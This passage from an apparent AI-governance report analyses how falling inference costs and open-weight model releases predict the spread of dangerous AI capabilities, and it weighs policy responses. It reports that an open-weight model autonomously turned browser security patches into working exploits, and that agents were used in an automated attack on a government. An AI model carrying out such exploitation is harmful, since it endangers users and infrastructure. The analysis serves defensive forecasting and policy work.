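| 5-fold | Low end of the estimates for a fixed score | 5.2 |
| 10-fold | Within the range for a fixed score | 3.7 |
| 40-fold | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for GPT-4's science score | 2.3 |
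| 390-fold | ARC Prize's figure for its puzzles | 1.4 |

The forecast depends mostly on r, the factor by which cost falls each year. The current cost and the target cost matter less because the formula uses their logarithms. If cost falls 10-fold a year, raising the target from $1 to $10 brings the date forward by one year. Estimates of o3's cost ranged from about $460 to $34,000 a puzzle, which gives forecasts of 2.7 to 4.5 years at the same rate and a $1 target.

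A forecaster could have applied the formula in December 2024, when the published estimate for o3 was about $3,400 a puzzle. If the cost fell 10-fold a year, it would have reached $11.64 after about two and a half years, and at 40-fold a year, after about a year and a half. GPT-5.2 Pro reached that cost in one year, with a slightly higher score. The o3 run was unusually wasteful, so typical capabilities may follow the formula more closely. But for people who need time to prepare, predicting too late a date does more harm than predicting one too early.

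Estimates of r also vary with the models compared. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports what pairs of models cost to run on cyberattack tasks that both always solved. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. If costs kept falling at these rates for a full year, they would fall 15-fold in the first comparison and about 9,000-fold in the second. Neither is a sensible basis for a forecast, since both compare the list prices of different companies.

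### Notice in the cases

The next table applies the two intervals to ten launches described earlier. The notice given by the demonstration is the deployment lag, except for the two speech recognisers, which had no earlier public demonstration that can be dated.

| Capability | Notice from the demonstration | First public news of cheaper running | Notice from the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neural speech recogniser on Android | Unknown | Research paper on quantization, 2011 | At least 7 months |
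| Better speech recognition, Google | None | TPU announcement, May 2016 | None |
| WaveNet voices | 13 months | Launch post | None |
| Neural translation, Google | 2 years | TPU announcement, May 2016 | 4 months at best |
| BERT ranking, Bing | 6 months | A manager's remarks, four months after launch | None |
| BERT ranking, Google | 12 months | Launch announcement | None |
| Generated search answers | 18 months | Earnings call, April 2024 | About 1 month |
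| o3's score on the ARC puzzles | 12 months | Launch of GPT-5.2 | None |
| Claude Mythos class | 2 months | Launch price, June 2026 | None |
| Dots | 2 months | OpenAI's switch to smaller models for some tasks | 4 weeks |

In six of the ten cases, the efficiency gain gave no early warning of wide use. Where both intervals are known, the demonstration always gave earlier warning than the gain. Companies usually announced their savings at launch or afterwards, when they had a product to advertise.

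Even the positive results are weak. The 2011 paper described a general technique, and its readers could not have known which product would use it or when. Google did not mention translation when it announced the TPU. The best example of a signal is the April 2024 earnings call, where Google disclosed an 80% cut in the cost of generated answers weeks before it launched them for everyone in the United States. That might be enough time for a competitor to prepare an announcement, but not for a government to write a rule.

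Two entries could be read as giving more warning. OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80% six months before GPT-5.2, but the released version had scored far below the o3 preview. The leaked Mythos draft gave about 11 weeks' notice that Anthropic was working on efficiency, but it described an intention, not an achieved saving.

All ten capabilities spread, at least to paying customers, so the table can't show how often an efficiency gain is not followed by wide use. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which concerns abilities that appear during training, sets a minimum standard for early-warning claims, under which forecasters should fix their criteria in advance, test the method on cases where the event did not happen, and report false alarms together with lead times. Nobody appears to have done this for serving costs.

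Some of the efficiency gains in the earlier cases were false alarms, because they made wide use possible but people's habits did not change to match. The price of reasoning fell sharply when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users were choosing a reasoning model seven months later. Google built a chip that could have handled a huge increase in voice use, but the increase was smaller than expected.

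Cases where wide use came before efficiency gains are more damaging to the claim. Muse, Grok Bot, Sora and ChatGPT reached the public while still expensive to run. Anyone waiting for personal agents to become cheap would have been warned only after the agents had spread. A company with enough money can subsidize wide use, so high serving costs do not guarantee that wide use is far away.

### Why outsiders learn about costs late

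Developers rarely publish what they spend on inference, and their prices don't reliably reflect it. A model can therefore become much cheaper to run before anyone outside the company notices.

A developer can also use an expensive capability internally long before selling it. It pays for the computation at cost, and a few hundred researchers need far fewer chips than a billion users. Google's staff had a better speech recogniser in 2013, but the public learned of its projected cost only years later. Today's leading companies give much of their computing to research, so they can run models that would be too expensive to offer widely. A public demonstration may therefore come well after the capability exists.

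Attackers need not wait for a low price either. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them find the capability worth acquiring. In the formula above, each actor therefore has its own target T. Starting from $4,560 and falling 10-fold a year, the cost would take 2.7 years to reach $10 and 5.7 years to reach one cent, which a free service might require. An attacker willing to pay $10,000 would not have to wait.

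Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the model worked without human input and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. A price of $1,000 would be too high for almost any consumer feature, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

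### How soon open-weight models catch up

Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw it. The time between the release of the best closed model and the release of an equally capable open-weight model therefore measures the critical period more directly than any price does.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index to when the open-weight model became downloadable. The lags were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

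The 93-day figure measures how far open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones. It includes the 29 days since Moonshot published its open model, so defenders had only 64 days of warning between the first public closed model at that level and Moonshot's.

Lags in cybersecurity are of most interest for misuse. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the scores behind it. GLM-5.3 had 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI also measures general ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates by date:

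| Estimate | Measured in | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The evidence conflicts on whether open-weight models lag further in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 on cyber tasks but only one from December 2025 overall.

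Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tried open-weight models on 11 tasks from its own work, the models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

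The lag also changes too quickly for simple extrapolation. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and had shrunk to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a chart of a similar gap to forecast that a frontier open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a 93-day gap on that date, so it had not closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had come close on another index, where it trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

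The release of a model's parameters depends more on a company's decision than on a gradual fall in cost, so it can come with little notice. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised to release the parameters by 4 November, 12 days later. An open release can also let use grow beyond what the developer's own chips can support, because other companies can serve the model on theirs. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

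A model that can be downloaded may still be too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at 4 bits each, they fill 1.5 trillion bytes of memory, or about 47 consumer graphics cards with 32 billion bytes each. Smaller models take longer to reach the same level of capability. Because models that fit on one consumer card lag the frontier by a year or less, Epoch AI concluded that any frontier capability would probably be available without restrictions within that time. In *a year to fix security*, a developer's blog post, jyn estimates that hardware for a small, fast model of the GLM family costs $5,000 to $15,000. That is a lot for a hobbyist, but an organised attacker could easily afford it.

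### What happened after the Mythos warning

Claude Mythos offers a partial test of whether such a warning is useful. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that cyber abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread beyond developers committed to using them safely. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, of the models Z.ai tested, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on one test of exploiting real flaws. Although GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index in October, the forecast of rapid spread was roughly right.

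The forecast of severe harm is harder to judge. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that little had changed more than a month after its release. He became less sure after a wave of critical software flaws came to light. He still thought that finding a flaw was only one step, since an attacker with the Firefox exploit would also have to lure people to a malicious page. Defenders had spent the intervening months finding and fixing flaws with Mythos, so the limited harm could mean that the alarm was exaggerated or the preparation worked. Attackers were also using open tools by then. Axios reported that researchers had found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

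### Proposals for using the signal

One proposal for getting early warning is to test models at a higher cost than ordinary users would pay. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests using more computation now to predict what models will do with less computation later, and tracking the cost of inference. An evaluator could run a test of dangerous abilities at 1, 10 and 100 times the usual budget and record the lowest budget at which the model succeeds. The formula would then give a rough date when the same abilities would be available at each lower price.

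*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends giving the model as much extra computation, fine-tuning and help with prompts as a motivated attacker would. But it concedes that there is no clear stopping point, because further improvement is always possible. Such tests are also expensive. At the o3 preview's cost per task, a hundred tasks would come to $456,000. This seems affordable for a large developer checking for a dangerous capability, but not for most outside researchers.

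Developers could also report what it cost to reach each result, as ARC Prize does for its puzzles. Pilz and colleagues want governments to set up ways for leading developers to share information about dangerous capabilities and the risk that those capabilities will spread. Cost reports would be hard to compare, since the cost of an answer depends on how busy the chips are. A developer that wanted to appear harmless could also choose a wasteful setting to raise its reported cost. If the figures were published, competitors could use them to estimate the developer's margins, and attackers could use them to plan a budget. Confidential reports to a government body would avoid both problems.

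Regulators could require developers to repeat safety tests whenever someone releases an open-weight model that matches one with known dangerous abilities. This would be a better trigger than a tenfold fall in the cost of running a model. At the usual rates of decline, 5-fold to 13-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes 11 to 17 months. Open-weight models have recently caught up in two to seven months, so a test triggered by cost would often come too late.

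To close the gap that Ord found in rules based on training computation alone, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference computation. MIRI's estimate of the trade-off between the two, 25 times more inference for a tenth of the training, implies a weight of about 0.72 for inference:

effective training computation (as a power of ten) = log<sub>10</sub>(training operations) + 0.72 × log<sub>10</sub>(extra computation per answer).

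The model in Ord's example, with 10<sup>24</sup> training operations and 10,000 times the usual computation per answer, would score 24 + 0.72 × 4 = 26.9, above California's threshold of 26. But users often choose how much computation to spend, so one model would have many scores, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control what users choose.

Pilz and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and watch for harmful use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that capabilities with a heavy inference cost may force users onto the cloud, which makes these checks more effective. The checks would become less effective as that cost fell, because users could move to their own machines. Government review has a gap too, as the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models did not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight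 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Controls that make a capability more expensive, such as limits on chip exports, delay its wide use. If a control multiplies the cost by k and costs fall r-fold a year, the delay is log(k) ÷ log(r) years. When costs fall 10-fold a year, a control that doubles the cost delays wide use by less than four months, and one that raises it tenfold delays it by a year. Sytsma concludes that such controls may not contain a capability permanently, and that governments should use the delay to build defences and control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

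Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment against biological weapons, and helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security against cyberattacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally for reducing the harm that a capability would cause at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows. These measures are useful even if nobody can predict when a capability will be widely used.

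Toner expects adaptation to fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive at once, or if critical systems prove too hard to repair in time. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. Cost trends would give no warning of that, because the attackers would already have the models.
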